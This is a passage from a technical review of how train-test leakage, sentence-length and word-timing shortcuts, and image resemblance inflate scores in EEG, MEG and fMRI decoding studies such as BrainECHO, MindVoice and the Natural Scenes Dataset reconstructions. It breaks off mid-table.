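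BrainECHO's input indicates the length of each segment. Li and colleagues cut the EEG at the segment's boundaries and pad it with zeros to 12 seconds, so the start of the zeros marks the segment's duration. They acknowledge that this may help the model, and they attribute some of its errors to sentences of similar length.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal shortcuts confound non-invasive auditory language decoding and motivate shortcut-free evaluation*, measured how much a model can infer from sentence length. They replaced the brain recordings with random noise but kept the timing. In one test, the listeners were new but the sentences were familiar, and the model labelled each moment of the input with its position, which reveals where the sentence ends. The phoneme error rate, which is like the word error rate but counts speech sounds, was 0.244 with noise and 0.362 with real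 recordings. The model did better with noise, presumably because length was the only information it had. On new sentences, it did poorly with both.

Zhang and colleagues did not test BrainECHO, which also labels positions. In BrainECHO's own noise test, Li and colleagues gave noise to a model trained on EEG, and the score collapsed. They take this as evidence that the model uses the connection between brain signals and text. But the score could also collapse for a model that normally relies on length, because noise is unlike its training data, so the test doesn't rule out that BrainECHO relies on length.

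To credit the score to brain activity, Li and colleagues would need to train a second model on noise with the original durations and show that it does much worse. They could also cut the EEG into fixed-length windows that ignore sentence boundaries. If BrainECHO still scored near 90, it would be remarkable evidence that one person's EEG can identify a passage using recordings of other people, though only from among known passages. Showing that it can produce text from brain activity would require testing it on new sentences and scoring higher than a language model that knows only how long each sentence is.

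### BrainECHO's four splits

Li and colleagues present four ways of dividing the data and argue that BrainECHO is robust to all of them.

| Their name | What they hold out | Are test sentences in training? | BLEU-1, Gwilliams | BLEU-1, Brennan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffling | a random tenth of the trials | yes | 73.35 | – |
| Session | the second session | yes | 75.24 | – |
| Sentence | a random tenth of the sentences, drawn separately for each listener | yes, from other listeners | 73.58 | 89.24 |
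| Subject | two listeners (Gwilliams) or three (Brennan) | yes | 75.05 | 89.78 |

The "sentence" split is the misleading one. Each listener has a different set of held-out sentences, so a sentence in one person's test set is in the training set for most of the others. In the Brennan corpus, each test segment is expected to have about 26 of its 33 recordings in the training set. The chance that all 33 miss it is 0.2³³, effectively zero. Li and colleagues acknowledge that training may cover all possible sentences under this split.

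The four Gwilliams scores lie within two points of each other. Li and colleagues conclude that the model handles differences between people and sessions well, "provided that all unique sentences are encountered during training". That condition holds in every row of the table, so the results give no evidence of how the model performs on new sentences.

The first of several reasons they give for this design is that they split pairs of audio and brain signal, so no individual brain recording appears in both training and test. This is true, but a test sentence that also appears in training is not new to the model, even if the noise in the two recordings is independent.

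They also argue that non-invasive signals are too noisy for more, and that systems with implanted electrodes likewise start from known sentences and expand their vocabulary step by step. They write that testing on completely unseen sentences would be "overly ambitious", citing NeuSpeech's score of 6.91 on the held-out story. Starting with a fixed set of sentences is reasonable, but a low score on new sentences shows what the method can do and is a poor reason to leave the test out. For a fixed set, the natural measure would be the share of sentences identified, with chance at one in 140, instead of BLEU, which readers associate with freely generated text.

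The last objection Li and colleagues address is that BrainECHO's first training stage, in which the model learns to compress the stories' audio, can include the audio of the test sentences. They reply that this stage only prepares a set of audio features and doesn't use the test listeners' brain signals. They are right about the brain signals, but the bigger leak is in the later stages, where the model learns to predict audio from other listeners' EEG and Whisper learns to turn this predicted audio into the right sentences. Without the Whisper training, BLEU-1 on Brennan was 39.64 instead of 89.78.

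Li and colleagues are more candid in the limitations section than in the abstract, saying that BrainECHO decodes within a predefined set of sentences. When they tried to decode new sentences from words or speech sounds that occurred in training, BLEU-1 did not exceed 10.

### Papers that test both familiar and new sentences

*MindVoice* (Bao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs audible speech from the Brennan and Gwilliams recordings and reports results under both a random split and an item-disjoint split. One part of the model predicts the words, another predicts the sound of the voice, and a speech generator combines them. The random split of Brennan is drawn separately for each listener, which makes it essentially what Li and colleagues call a sentence split, so the name of a split is not enough to tell whether it leaks.

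In *SENSE*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) also generate speech, but from a different EEG dataset, the N400 corpus. Its sentences are unconnected, and each ends in either a sensible or a nonsensical word. The nonsensical endings evoke a brain response called the N400. They trained on 18 people hearing 400 sentences each and held out two other people and 40 other sentences, which gives three test sets: new sentences heard by familiar people (720 trials), familiar sentences heard by new people (800), and new sentences heard by new people (80).

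Both papers transcribe the generated speech automatically and compare the transcript with the original using BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure similarity of meaning. They rescale the score so that unrelated sentences average about 0 and identical ones get 1. The table shows these scores multiplied by 100. It also includes FESDE, an earlier speech model that Bao and colleagues retrained for comparison.

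| Model | Corpus | Measure | Familiar sentences | New sentences | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuSpeech | Gwilliams | BLEU-1 | 60.3 | 6.5 | 53.8 |
| MindVoice | Brennan | BERTScore | 37.9 | 12.0 | 25.9 |
| MindVoice | Gwilliams | BERTScore | 44.1 | 32.4 | 11.7 |
| FESDE | Brennan | BERTScore | 18.9 | 10.3 | 8.6 |
| FESDE | Gwilliams | BERTScore | 21.9 | 18.8 | 3.1 |
| SENSE, new listeners | N400 | BERTScore | 10.9 | 8.5 | 2.4 |
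| SENSE, new listeners | N400 | Word error rate (lower is better) | 99.5 | 101.9 | 2.4 |

On the Brennan corpus, MindVoice loses about two thirds of its score on new sentences, and its lead over FESDE shrinks from 19 points to less than two. As with the Stanford pictures, the better model gains more from the leak. Memorized sentences may not explain the whole loss, because voice similarity also fell, from 0.664 to 0.245, even though the same narrator read the whole chapter. The version trained on the clean split seems to have worked badly in general.

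The Gwilliams result is more encouraging, because MindVoice keeps almost three quarters of its score on new sentences. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the better signal of MEG and the larger amount of data, and conclude that the model learns a mapping that goes beyond particular sentences. Their noise test, where the score fell to 11.0, is only limited support for this, because they ran it only under the random split and on a model trained on real MEG. Sentence length may again be a clue, since MindVoice's output tends to be longer when the true sentence is longer, and matching the length could make an otherwise wrong sentence look more similar. Training a version on noise under the sentence split would show how much of the 32.4 comes from MEG.

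An item-disjoint split is practical with this corpus. *MEG-XL* (2026), which describes a model for decoding single words, also uses one for the Gwilliams data. This kind of split removes the leak through repeated sentences but not the timing cues. Zhang and colleagues found that noise did about as well as brain recordings in such a test, because the spacing of the input windows reveals how long each word is.

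SENSE gains little from familiar sentences, mainly because it rarely gets the words right in any condition. For new listeners, its word error rate was 99.5 percent on familiar sentences and 101.9 percent on new ones, while a system that produced no words would have a rate of 100 percent. BERTScore for new sentences from familiar listeners was 9.6, between the two values in the table. Park and colleagues compute BERTScore only on sentences with sensible endings, so the smallest test set contributes perhaps 40 transcripts.

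The new sentences may also closely resemble training sentences. The N400 design keeps the beginning of a sentence fixed and changes only the last word. Unless Park and colleagues put both versions of a sentence in the same split, many of the 40 held-out sentences would differ from a training sentence by one word. The comparison would then understate the effect of familiar text.

SENSE also recognised sentences much less often than BrainECHO. For new listeners and sentences with sensible endings, Park and colleagues found that the model's internal summary of the EEG was closest to the right sentence out of 440 only 2.8 percent of the time, about 12 times chance. BrainECHO's scores imply a rate of 89 percent for 140 segments. By the formula q(1 − g), a model that seldom recognises a sentence can gain little from having seen it before. The N400 sentences also have more controlled timing than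 a story, which probably makes them harder to identify by length, but the two models differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to timing alone.

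## Matching brain recordings to speech segments

A retrieval model only ranks a list of speech clips by how well each fits a few seconds of brain activity, so unlike a decoder that writes text, it can't raise its score by producing fluent English or repeating a memorized sentence. The chance level is easy to calculate. The main studies keep the test clips out of training, and their scores on MEG are still hundreds of times higher than chance. But in some related tests, models scored high by relying on timing instead of brain activity, and an item-disjoint split doesn't always prevent this.

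### From a recording to a ranked list

*Decoding speech from non-invasive brain recordings* (Défossez, Caucheteux and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) introduced the setup that most later work follows, using MEG and EEG from 169 people in four public datasets. Zhang and colleagues adopted it with small changes in *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (a different paper from *Temporal shortcuts*, the study of sentence length by Zhang, Li and colleagues). Their procedure has six steps.

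1. For each word, cut out three seconds of the recording, from half a second before the word begins to 2.5 seconds after. Shift the window by 150 milliseconds, because the brain responds with a delay.
2. Feed the matching three seconds of audio to wav2vec 2.0, a speech model that had already trained on 56,000 hours of recordings. Its output is a grid of numbers, 1,024 for each of 360 points in time.
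3. Use a neural network to turn the brain recording into a grid of the same shape.
4. Multiply the two grids entry by entry and add up the products. The sum is the clip's score.
5. Score every clip on the list this way, sort the clips, and note the position of the right one.
6. Repeat for every test recording, then compute R@1 from the positions.

Only the network in step 3 is trained. During training, the scores s₁, s₂ and so on of the clips in a batch become probabilities,

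p_j = exp(s_j) ÷ Σₖ exp(s_k),

and the network adjusts its weights to make −log p as small as possible for the right clip. If three clips score 2, 1 and 0 and the first is right, its probability is 0.67. If all three have the same score, it is 0.33. The network therefore improves only by learning what distinguishes one clip from the others, an approach known as contrastive training.

Défossez and colleagues had first trained a network to predict the sound directly, but its predictions mostly contained a vague component common to all speech. Averaged over the four datasets, the top ten candidates included the right clip 10.5 percent of the time with direct prediction and 34.5 percent of the time with contrastive training. Replacing the simple description of the sound with wav2vec's raised the contrastive figure to 47.5 percent.

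The right clip is always on the list, so the test requires a recording of what the person heard. d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* that this requirement limits the test's practical use. Including the right clip is not item leakage, because the model receives the list when it is tested and none of the clips on it has to occur in training.

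### Splitting by what people heard

Défossez and colleagues assigned each three-second segment of speech to training, validation or test, and used the same assignment for all listeners and sessions. They kept every sentence within a single set and dropped segments that overlapped across sets. For the Gwilliams corpus, this left 6,171 segments for training and 1,594 for testing.

Zhang and colleagues identify each speech clip by its audio file, start time and end time, and put all brain recordings of the same clip in the same set. They assign 70 percent of the clips to training, 10 percent to validation and 20 percent to testing. Their Gwilliams test set has 71,736 brain recordings but only 1,464 different clips, with 49 recordings per clip, one from each session in the corpus.

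The key depends on the position in an audio file, not on the words. If the same text occurred in two files, it would have two keys and could end up on both sides of the split. To rule this out, researchers also have to compare the transcripts.

Splitting by sentence also leaves some training clips overlapping test sentences at the boundaries. If the last word of a training sentence starts at 10.0 seconds and a test sentence begins at 10.4, the word's audio clip runs from 9.5 to 12.5 seconds and includes 2.1 seconds of the test sentence. Zhang and colleagues remove training and validation windows that overlap with test windows, but they describe this step only for Gwilliams.

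The 1,464 clips are also not independent tests. They come from 123 sentences in four stories, and clips from the same sentence overlap heavily because a new clip starts with every word. The result therefore depends on those sentences, however many people heard them.

### Scores on new speech

The table shows results from three studies. MOUS is a Dutch corpus in which 96 people listened to unconnected sentences and word lists in an MEG scanner. *Interpretable MEG Decoding of Perceived Speech* describes a smaller model whose weights researchers can trace back to places in the brain.

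| Corpus | Study | Clips on the list | Chance, R@1 (%) | R@1 (%) | R@10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gwilliams (MEG) | Défossez and colleagues | 1,594 | 0.06 | 44 | 72.5 |
| Gwilliams (MEG) | Zhang and colleagues | 1,464 | 0.07 | 44.4 | 73.6 |
| Gwilliams (MEG) | *Interpretable MEG Decoding* | 1,005 | 0.10 | 39.8 | 70.4 |
| MOUS (MEG) | Défossez and colleagues | 1,465 | 0.07 | 36 | 67.2 |
| MOUS (MEG) | Zhang and colleagues | 825 | 0.12 | 21.7 | 46.6 |
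| Brennan (EEG) | Défossez and colleagues | 242 | 0.41 | – | 31.4 |
| Brennan (EEG) | Zhang and colleagues | 388 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 7.2 |

On the Gwilliams MEG corpus, Zhang and colleagues' model ranks the correct clip first about 650 times as often as chance, even though the training data contained no one's response to that clip. This is much better evidence that MEG carries information about new speech than any text score from the same corpus.

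R@1 on the Brennan EEG recordings is below 1 percent. Judging by its text scores on the same recordings, BrainECHO picked the right segment out of 140 about 89 percent of the time, but it had trained on every segment and had access to each one's length. The two tests also differ in other ways, such as segment length, so the gap between them doesn't measure the inflation.

The length of the list affects the scores. One model from Zhang and colleagues had an R@1 of 52.6 percent on the 742 validation clips and 44.1 percent on the 1,464 test clips. Some of that difference may arise because they used the validation set to decide when to stop training. Researchers who follow the same split can end up with lists of different lengths. *Mitigating Subject Dependency in EEG Decoding with Subject-Specific Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) follows the split of Défossez and colleagues but has 1,363 test segments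 instead of 1,594.

List length can't explain the results on MOUS and Brennan. Zhang and colleagues had a shorter list for MOUS than Défossez and colleagues, which should make the task easier, yet their R@1 was 14 points lower. Their closest copy of the original network did even worse, at 13.4 percent. They had to estimate the start of each Dutch word with speech recognition software, which can be off by a few hundred milliseconds, but they expected this to reduce accuracy only slightly. On Brennan, their R@10 was 7.2 percent, compared with 31.4 percent for Défossez and colleagues. They attributed their result to the difficulty of EEG, but that doesn't explain why the earlier group did so much better with the same recordings. Both groups kept the test segments out of training, so a clean split evidently doesn't guarantee that two laboratories will get similar scores.

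A high R@1 is also weak evidence that the model decodes words. *Interpretable MEG Decoding* tested this by replacing the MEG recorded during a feature of the speech, such as a vowel or a pause, with MEG from another moment. Of 19 features, 15 contributed to the score, and silence, loudness, vowels and the onsets of sounds had the largest effects. The model seems to match the rhythm and sound of a clip more than its meaning. It is still using brain responses to speech, and the authors removed eye and heart signals before training to ensure this.

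### When the length gives the sentence away

Retrieval with fixed three-second windows hides how long a sentence is. To show what happens when length is not hidden, Zhang and colleagues ran a separate test without audio retrieval. They trained a network to turn MEG into input for Whisper and measured how often Whisper ranked the correct next token (a word or part of a word) first.

In one version, the input covered a whole sentence. The researchers padded shorter sentences to a common length and marked the real part, which gave the model the length of each sentence. In the other version, they cut the recordings into three-second pieces. They then ran both versions on random noise in place of MEG.

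| Input | Whole sentences (%) | Three-second pieces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real MEG | 90.6 | 5.10 |
| Noise | 66.3 | 1.53 |
| Random guessing | 0.8 | 0.05 |

With whole sentences, the model got two thirds of the tokens right without any brain data. With three-second pieces, the score for real MEG fell from 90.6 to 5.1 percent, so almost all of the original score depended on the whole-sentence format. The remaining noise score of 1.53 percent is 30 times the rate of random guessing, although Zhang and colleagues call it near chance. The model may have learned only which tokens are common. Real MEG scored 3.6 points higher than noise.

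The abstract attributes the collapse to both the fixed length and the item-disjoint split, but no experiment changes one while holding the other constant, so it's unclear how much each contributed. The appendix explains how the two versions cut up the recordings, but not whether they split the sentences differently.

Sentence length and repeated sentences probably both contributed, because a sentence's length doesn't contain its words. A model could get from "4.3 seconds" to the right words if it had seen the sentence in training. Otherwise, the test must have supplied the true previous words, as in the ZuCo studies, and Whisper predicted the next ones using the statistics of English. To separate the causes, researchers would have to train four versions, with whole sentences and three-second pieces, each under a random and an item-disjoint split, and run all four on both MEG and noise.

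The paper's closest test of the effect of repeated clips is a retrieval experiment on held-out recording sessions, with windows of fixed length. R@1 was 17.0 percent, against 44.4 percent for new clips, even though all the test clips also occurred in training. However, the list had 7,011 clips, almost five times as many as the 1,464 in the list of new clips, and the model was also tested on a new session. Scoring it on a list of 1,464 clips from training would give a fairer comparison.

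Zhang and colleagues ruled out a length cue for the main retrieval test. When they gave the trained model noise instead of MEG, R@1 was 0.079 percent, and chance is 0.068 percent.

Sentence length can still inflate scores through the list of candidates. In 95.7 percent of the model's errors, its first choice came from the wrong sentence. Zhang and colleagues therefore added up the evidence from all windows of a sentence and gave a bonus to clips from the sentences with the most support, which raised R@1 from 44 to 52 percent. This method has to correct for the number of clips per sentence. Without the correction, R@1 rose to 71 percent, largely because the method favored long sentences. Long sentences supply more test windows as well as more clips, so favoring them often gives the right answer.

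### New sentences, familiar words

A test sentence can be new to a model even if all its words appeared in the training data. *Mitigating Subject Dependency* describes a version of the Gwilliams split in which the training segments contain 1,810 different words and the test segments 846, with a 64 percent overlap. Whether this overlap is a leak depends on what researchers claim the model can do.

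The question matters most in studies that decode single words. d'Ascoli and colleagues trained a model on nine datasets with 723 people who read or listened to sentences in Dutch, English or French. For each word, the model receives three seconds of EEG or MEG starting when the word begins, and predicts the word's *embedding*, the numbers a language model uses to represent the word. The decoded word is the one on a fixed list whose embedding is closest to the prediction. The list usually contains the 250 most frequent words in the dataset.

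They assigned sentences to the three sets by a rule that puts a given sentence in the same set for every participant. Common words such as "the" still occur in all three sets. To keep such words from dominating the result, they computed accuracy for each word separately and then averaged over words. The correct word was among the model's top ten guesses up to 37 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent by chance.

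If the claim is that the model can tell which of 250 known words a person perceived, the same words can appear in both training and test data because they are classes, like the six categories of the Stanford pictures. Each new sentence provides a new instance of a known word.

The same split leaks if the claim is that the model can decode any word. The model may have learned a separate pattern for each common word, which would not help it decode words outside its training data. Only a test on words that never occur in training can support this claim.

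d'Ascoli and colleagues ran such a test on the words that happened to be missing from the training set. Accuracy was significantly above chance but lower than for familiar words, and among familiar words it rose with the number of training examples. They point out that missing words are usually rare, which could make them harder for other reasons. Deliberately removing some common words from training and then testing on them would separate the two explanations.

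### The gap between two words

The second stage of d'Ascoli and colleagues' model is a transformer that processes all the words of a sentence together. This stage improved accuracy by half on average, which they attribute to context. Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, found that most of this improvement can be achieved without brain activity.

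The windows are three seconds long, but words follow each other much faster. Suppose "the" starts at 10.00 seconds and the next word at 10.12. The two windows then run from 10.00 to 13.00 and from 10.12 to 13.12, so they share 2.88 seconds of the same recording, shifted by 0.12 seconds. A network that sees both windows can find the shift by sliding one along the other until they match:

d = the shift ℓ that minimizes Σₙ (xᵢ[n + ℓ] − xᵢ₊₁[n])²,

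where xᵢ and xᵢ₊₁ are the two windows and n counts the points in time. The shift is the time between the starts of the two words, which closely follows the length of the first one (the correlation is 0.90). A short gap suggests "the" or "of", and a long one suggests a longer word.

Jayalath and Parker Jones tested this on LibriBrain100, which contains about 80 hours of MEG from one person listening to audiobooks, podcasts and single sentences. None of the speech or recording sessions in their test set appeared in training. The task was to pick the right word out of the 50 most frequent, so chance was 2 percent. In some versions, they replaced the MEG with an artificial signal unrelated to the speech.

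| Input | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| MEG, all words of a sentence together | 22.3 |
| Artificial signal with the same overlaps, all words together | 22.0 |
| Only the time between words | 22.9 |
| MEG, one word at a time | 9.5 |
| Artificial signal without overlaps, all words together | 5.8 |

The artificial signal did as well as the brain recordings, and the result held for 32 other listeners and two other datasets. The original study contains further evidence, in that using the whole sentence helped in all but two of its nine datasets. In those two, participants read words that appeared at a constant rate, so the gaps between words carried no information.

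The last row should be at chance but is higher, perhaps because the network could still use a word's position in the sentence. The MEG score of 9.5 percent comes from a model that processes one window at a time and cannot use position. That score should therefore be compared with 2 percent, and the difference is a modest but real effect of brain activity.

Unlike a sentence's length, a word's length can help the model on sentences it has not seen, because common words occur in every split and a word like "the" is short in all of them. Holding out more text would hardly weaken this shortcut. The fixed windows that removed the length cue from retrieval don't prevent it either, because the network recovers the timing by comparing windows.

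The task allows a model to use the word times, since the experimenters supply them. But researchers credit the score to brain activity, and a patient who only imagines speaking can't supply the time at which each word begins. A system could record each attempted word separately, as Jayalath and Parker Jones suggest, but the gaps between words would then reveal little about the words themselves.

Their solution was to decode each word on its own. They combined the predictions with a language model and tested the system on 100 short sentences that a hospital patient might want to say, assembled from MEG recordings of individual words from a 92-word vocabulary. The word error rate was 65.6 percent with one recording per word and 36.6 percent with five. The language model alone, given only the number of words, had an error rate of 73.8 percent. The method that decodes all words together had an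 error rate of 79.4 percent with the same language model and five recordings per word. When the researchers shuffled the brain predictions between words, their own system's error rate rose from 36.6 to 88.3 percent, so the system depends on the brain responses to the particular words.

Jayalath and Parker Jones list about a dozen later studies and benchmarks that use or evaluate the joint method, including several of their own, though not all of them necessarily have the same problem. Brain2Qwerty, which decodes typed characters from MEG recorded while people type, also processes neighboring windows together. Its accuracy was 34.9 percent with real MEG and 6.8 percent with an artificial signal, and chance is 3.45 percent. The rhythm of typing evidently reveals much less about a letter than the rhythm of speech reveals about a word.

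## Viewed images: new pictures that resemble training pictures

In vision studies, resemblance between training and test pictures can survive an item-disjoint split, as timing cues did in the speech studies. Every test picture may be new and still look much like pictures in the training set. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues argue in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) that this resemblance explains much of the success of recent methods for turning fMRI recordings into realistic pictures of what a person saw.

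### The Natural Scenes Dataset

The Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD) contains fMRI recordings of eight people who each looked at up to 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 sessions. The photographs come from COCO, a public collection of captioned everyday scenes. Each one appeared for three seconds, up to three times. All eight people saw a shared set of 1,000 photographs, and only one person saw most of the others.

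Researchers usually train a separate model for each person on that person's own photographs and test it on the shared ones. For the four participants who finished all sessions, *Versatile Framework with Semantic and Structural guidance for Image Reconstruction* (2026) reports 8,859 pictures and 24,980 trials for training, and 982 pictures and 2,770 trials for testing. No picture appears in both sets, and *Neurons++* (2026) still uses this split.

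The methods work in two steps. A translator, often ridge regression, uses brain activity to predict the features an image model would compute for the viewed picture. A generator then produces a picture from those features. Shirakawa and colleagues examined StableDiffusionReconstruction, by Takagi and Nishimoto, and Brain-Diffuser, by Ozcelik and VanRullen. Both predict features from CLIP, a model that represents pictures and captions in a shared format, and pass them to a diffusion model, which can generate a realistic photograph from a text description. The methods use captions only in training, and during testing the translator receives only the fMRI recording.

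For comparison, they used iCNN, an older method without text that came from the laboratory of Kamitani, the critique's senior author.

### About 40 kinds of picture

To measure the overlap, Shirakawa and colleagues mapped the CLIP features of the captions with UMAP, which places similar items close together on a flat map. The map had about 40 separate clusters, and a single word such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis" could describe each. Test pictures fell into the same clusters as training pictures. The researchers also used DreamSim, a measure of how alike two pictures look, to find the training pictures closest to a given test picture. The matches had the same subject and often the same layout.

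The figure of 40 was judged by eye, and UMAP can make gaps between groups look cleaner than they are, although a second choice of settings gave a similar map. The DreamSim evidence consists of example pictures. But other researchers had noticed the same thing. *Reconstructing the Mind's Eye* (2023), which introduced the MindEye method, mentions more than a dozen zebras among the 982 test pictures.

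### Holding out a whole kind of picture

To find out how much the methods depend on familiar kinds of picture, Shirakawa and colleagues sorted the photographs into 40 clusters and left out one cluster at a time. To predict the skiing pictures in the test set, for example, they trained the translator without any skiing pictures. They trained a control version on the same number of pictures, drawn from all 40 clusters. They checked whether the predicted features were closer to the average of the right cluster than to the averages of the other 39, which happens by chance 2.5 percent of the time.

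Accuracy dropped substantially for every cluster left out of training, and for many it was 0 percent. The translator did worse than chance because it placed the new pictures among the kinds it was trained on.

The mathematics of ridge regression makes this likely. For a new brain recording, the predicted features are

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N,

where y₁ to y_N are the features of the N training pictures and the weights m depend on the new recording. The prediction is always a mixture of training features. If all training pictures showed zebras or airplanes, the prediction for a ski slope would be some blend of zebra and airplane. Shirakawa and colleagues call this *output dimension collapse*.

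A mixture can still represent something new if the training pictures differ in enough independent ways. In simulations with a fixed amount of training data, the translator never identified a new cluster after training on a few clusters, but after training on many, it identified new clusters as reliably as familiar ones. The number of clusters needed grew in proportion to the number of feature dimensions. By this account, NSD needs more varied pictures, and adding pictures of the same 40 kinds would help little.

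### The same methods on another dataset

Deeprecon, also from Kamitani's laboratory, has 1,200 training pictures. Its test pictures are 50 photographs from object categories that don't occur in training and 40 artificial images such as simple shapes. *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (2025) reports that each training picture was shown five times and each test picture 20 times. The dataset had no captions, so Shirakawa and colleagues paid online workers to write five for each training picture.

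On NSD, Brain-Diffuser captured the layout and content of most test pictures. On Deeprecon, both text-guided methods still produced realistic scenes, but these resembled what the person had seen much less. Even for plain geometric shapes, they produced images that looked like photographs. The older iCNN gave recognisable results on both datasets.

Deeprecon has far fewer training pictures than NSD, which could hurt the text-guided methods regardless of whether the test pictures resemble the training pictures. Holding out clusters within NSD is the better test because the control version had the same amount of data.

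When Shirakawa and colleagues gave the text-guided methods a picture's true features instead of features predicted from brain activity, the methods produced a different picture with a similar meaning. Even perfect prediction of the features would therefore not have given a faithful reconstruction. The researchers conclude that the published reconstructions largely combine classification into familiar categories with invention by the generator.

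### Scores that hide the problem

Many reconstruction studies report *pairwise identification*, which is how often a prediction is closer to the true picture than to another test picture. Chance is 50 percent. With whole clusters held out, this score often stayed above chance even when the translator never found the right cluster.

Shirakawa and colleagues give a formula for a test set with k equally large categories. Suppose a model can't tell pictures of one category apart and picks the right one from two different categories with probability q. Its score is then

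0.5 ÷ k + q × (1 − 1 ÷ k).

With q = 1, that is 75 percent for two categories. For 40 categories it is 98.75 percent, so a model that recognised only the kind of scene could score almost perfectly.

They also tried a test in which the true picture competed with all 8,859 training pictures. This is much harder because the wrong answers are the same training features that the prediction mixes together. Brain-Diffuser's predicted CLIP features were closest to the true picture in nearly 0 percent of cases, while some of iCNN's features did moderately well.

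MindEye is an exception, because it identified more than a picture's cluster. For one participant, it found the exact picture among the 982 test pictures 93.2 percent of the time. A model that could identify only the cluster would have to guess among about 25 pictures and would be right about 4 percent of the time. NSD recordings evidently contain a lot of information about particular pictures. But the training set covers the same kinds of picture as the test set, so the result doesn't measure how well MindEye would handle a new kind.

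### Plausible pictures from shuffled brain data

Takagi and Nishimoto generated five images for each test picture and presented the one most similar to the true picture. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this procedure after shuffling each voxel's values across the test pictures, which destroys any link between recording and picture. Some of the results still looked convincing. These examples show that the procedure can mislead, but not how often. It can mislead because the generator tends to draw the few kinds of scene in the test set, so five attempts have a fair chance of including the right kind.

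Neither pair of researchers seems to have published a reply. In a later report, Takagi and Nishimoto replaced their earlier selection method and chose three of the five images at random. Ozcelik and VanRullen had never used the earlier method. Both pairs had released their code, which made the reanalysis possible.

The dispute has since moved to imagined pictures. In *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (2025), Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues reanalyse a 2024 study of reconstruction from mental imagery, which Nishimoto co-wrote, and raise several objections to its methods.

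The 2024 critique describes other ways resemblance could inflate scores. One study reconstructed music from fMRI using 540 pieces from ten genres, with the same genres in training and test. In a film dataset from 2011, many test frames were nearly identical to training frames, probably because the split separated neighbouring frames. The image models could also inflate scores, since CLIP and the diffusion models were trained on huge web collections that probably include COCO, and therefore NSD's test pictures.

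### THINGS-EEG: new concepts as well as new pictures

THINGS-EEG2 has a stricter design than NSD. It contains EEG from ten people looking at pictures of objects, with a new picture every 200 milliseconds. Many papers call it THINGS-EEG, which is also the name of an older dataset.

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts (such as "antelope" or "wok") | 1,654 | 200 others |
| Pictures per concept | 10 | 1 |
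| Showings of each picture | 4 | 80 |
| Trials per participant | 66,160 | 16,000 |

In the standard test, a model turns EEG into an image embedding and ranks the 200 test pictures by how well they match it. Chance for R@1 is 0.5 percent. The test is *concept-disjoint*, so if a test picture shows an antelope, the training set has no pictures of antelopes. Related concepts, such as other animals, can still appear in training, but 1,654 concepts offer far more variety than 40 clusters.

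Whether the test concepts are new to the model depends on how researchers split the data. The companion dataset THINGS-MEG has 1,854 concepts with 12 pictures each, and its 200 test concepts are among them. In *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment*, Du, Dai and colleagues (2026) removed those 200 and trained on the other 1,654. *MindAlign* (2026) lists all 1,854 as its training set. If its model did train on all of them, its test used new pictures of concepts the model had already seen.

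### When "susceptible" is right

Kilgallen and colleagues list the datasets THINGS-EEG, THINGS-EEG2 and Alljoined1 as "susceptible" to the leak they found in the Stanford data, because participants saw the same pictures repeatedly. They attribute the leak to using the same pictures in both training and test data, not to the repetition itself, so these datasets are at risk only when they are split that way. This leak doesn't affect scores from the standard test, because none of its pictures or concepts appear in training.

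It does apply when researchers set the official split aside and divide the 80 showings of each test picture between training and test. In a pilot study reported in *Disentangling EEG Signals for Visual Decoding*, Ripoll, Andres and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on three recording sessions and tested it on the fourth. It correctly identified the picture on screen, out of 200 possible answers, 10.7 percent of the time. It also identified the previous picture and the next three at above-chance rates.

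That use is legitimate, because they wanted to know how many pictures leave a trace in one second of EEG. As in the Stanford case, the score would be poor evidence that a model recognises antelopes in general.

### One picture per concept

With only one picture of each concept on the list, a model can find the right one by its appearance without recognising the object. Du and colleagues found evidence of this when they trained models to match EEG to different layers of an image-recognition network. Early layers describe edges and textures, and late layers describe what kind of object is present. R@1 was 55.9 percent with the final layer of a large network and 82.6 percent with a layer a little past the middle. For EEG recorded while a person looked at an ostrich, the higher-scoring model ranked the ostrich first, and its next choices included a baby crib and a table, which also have thin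 legs. The final-layer model mostly returned animals.

Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroscience-inspired Staged Representation Learning with Disentangled Coarse- and Fine-Grained Semantics*, tested the same model on the standard list and on a longer one with 11 more pictures of each test concept, for a total of 2,400 candidates. They used the same EEG recordings for both.

| Test | Chance, R@1 (%) | R@1 (%) |
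|---|---|---|
| Standard list, 200 pictures | 0.5 | 55.0 |
| Expanded list, any picture of the right concept | 0.5 | 17.1 |
| Expanded list, the exact picture | 0.04 | 5.9 |

When the model chose the right concept, it picked the exact picture about a third of the time. A random choice would be right one time in twelve, so the model has some information about the individual picture.

The score may have dropped from 55.0 percent because the original 200 pictures are unusually easy to tell apart. The part of the model that matches early visual features scored 27.9 percent on the standard list, but on the longer one it found the right concept only 1.0 percent of the time. The longer list alone can't explain the drop. If the added pictures were no harder to reject than the original ones, a picture that ranks first among 200 would usually rank among the first dozen of 2,400, so the exact picture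 should make the top ten for roughly half of the recordings. It did so for 28.6 percent. The 11 new pictures of the same concept aren't the main reason either, since the top-ranked picture showed a different concept 83 percent of the time.

The expanded test still uses EEG responses to one picture per concept. To test whether a model recognises antelopes, researchers would need recordings of people looking at several antelope pictures.

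Better retrieval also doesn't guarantee better reconstruction. Jo, Jeong and Suk (*Beyond Alignment*, 2026) fed the output of several recent THINGS-EEG models to the same image generator. Retrieval scores differed by up to 76 percent from the baseline, but the quality of the generated pictures improved much less.

### Eighty showings averaged into one

The standard test averages all 80 recordings of a test picture before decoding, which cuts independent noise to about a ninth. Ripoll and colleagues reran three published models with their original code to compare averaging with decoding each recording separately.

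| Model | R@1, average of 80 showings (%) | R@1, one showing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UBP | 50.5 | 5.0 |
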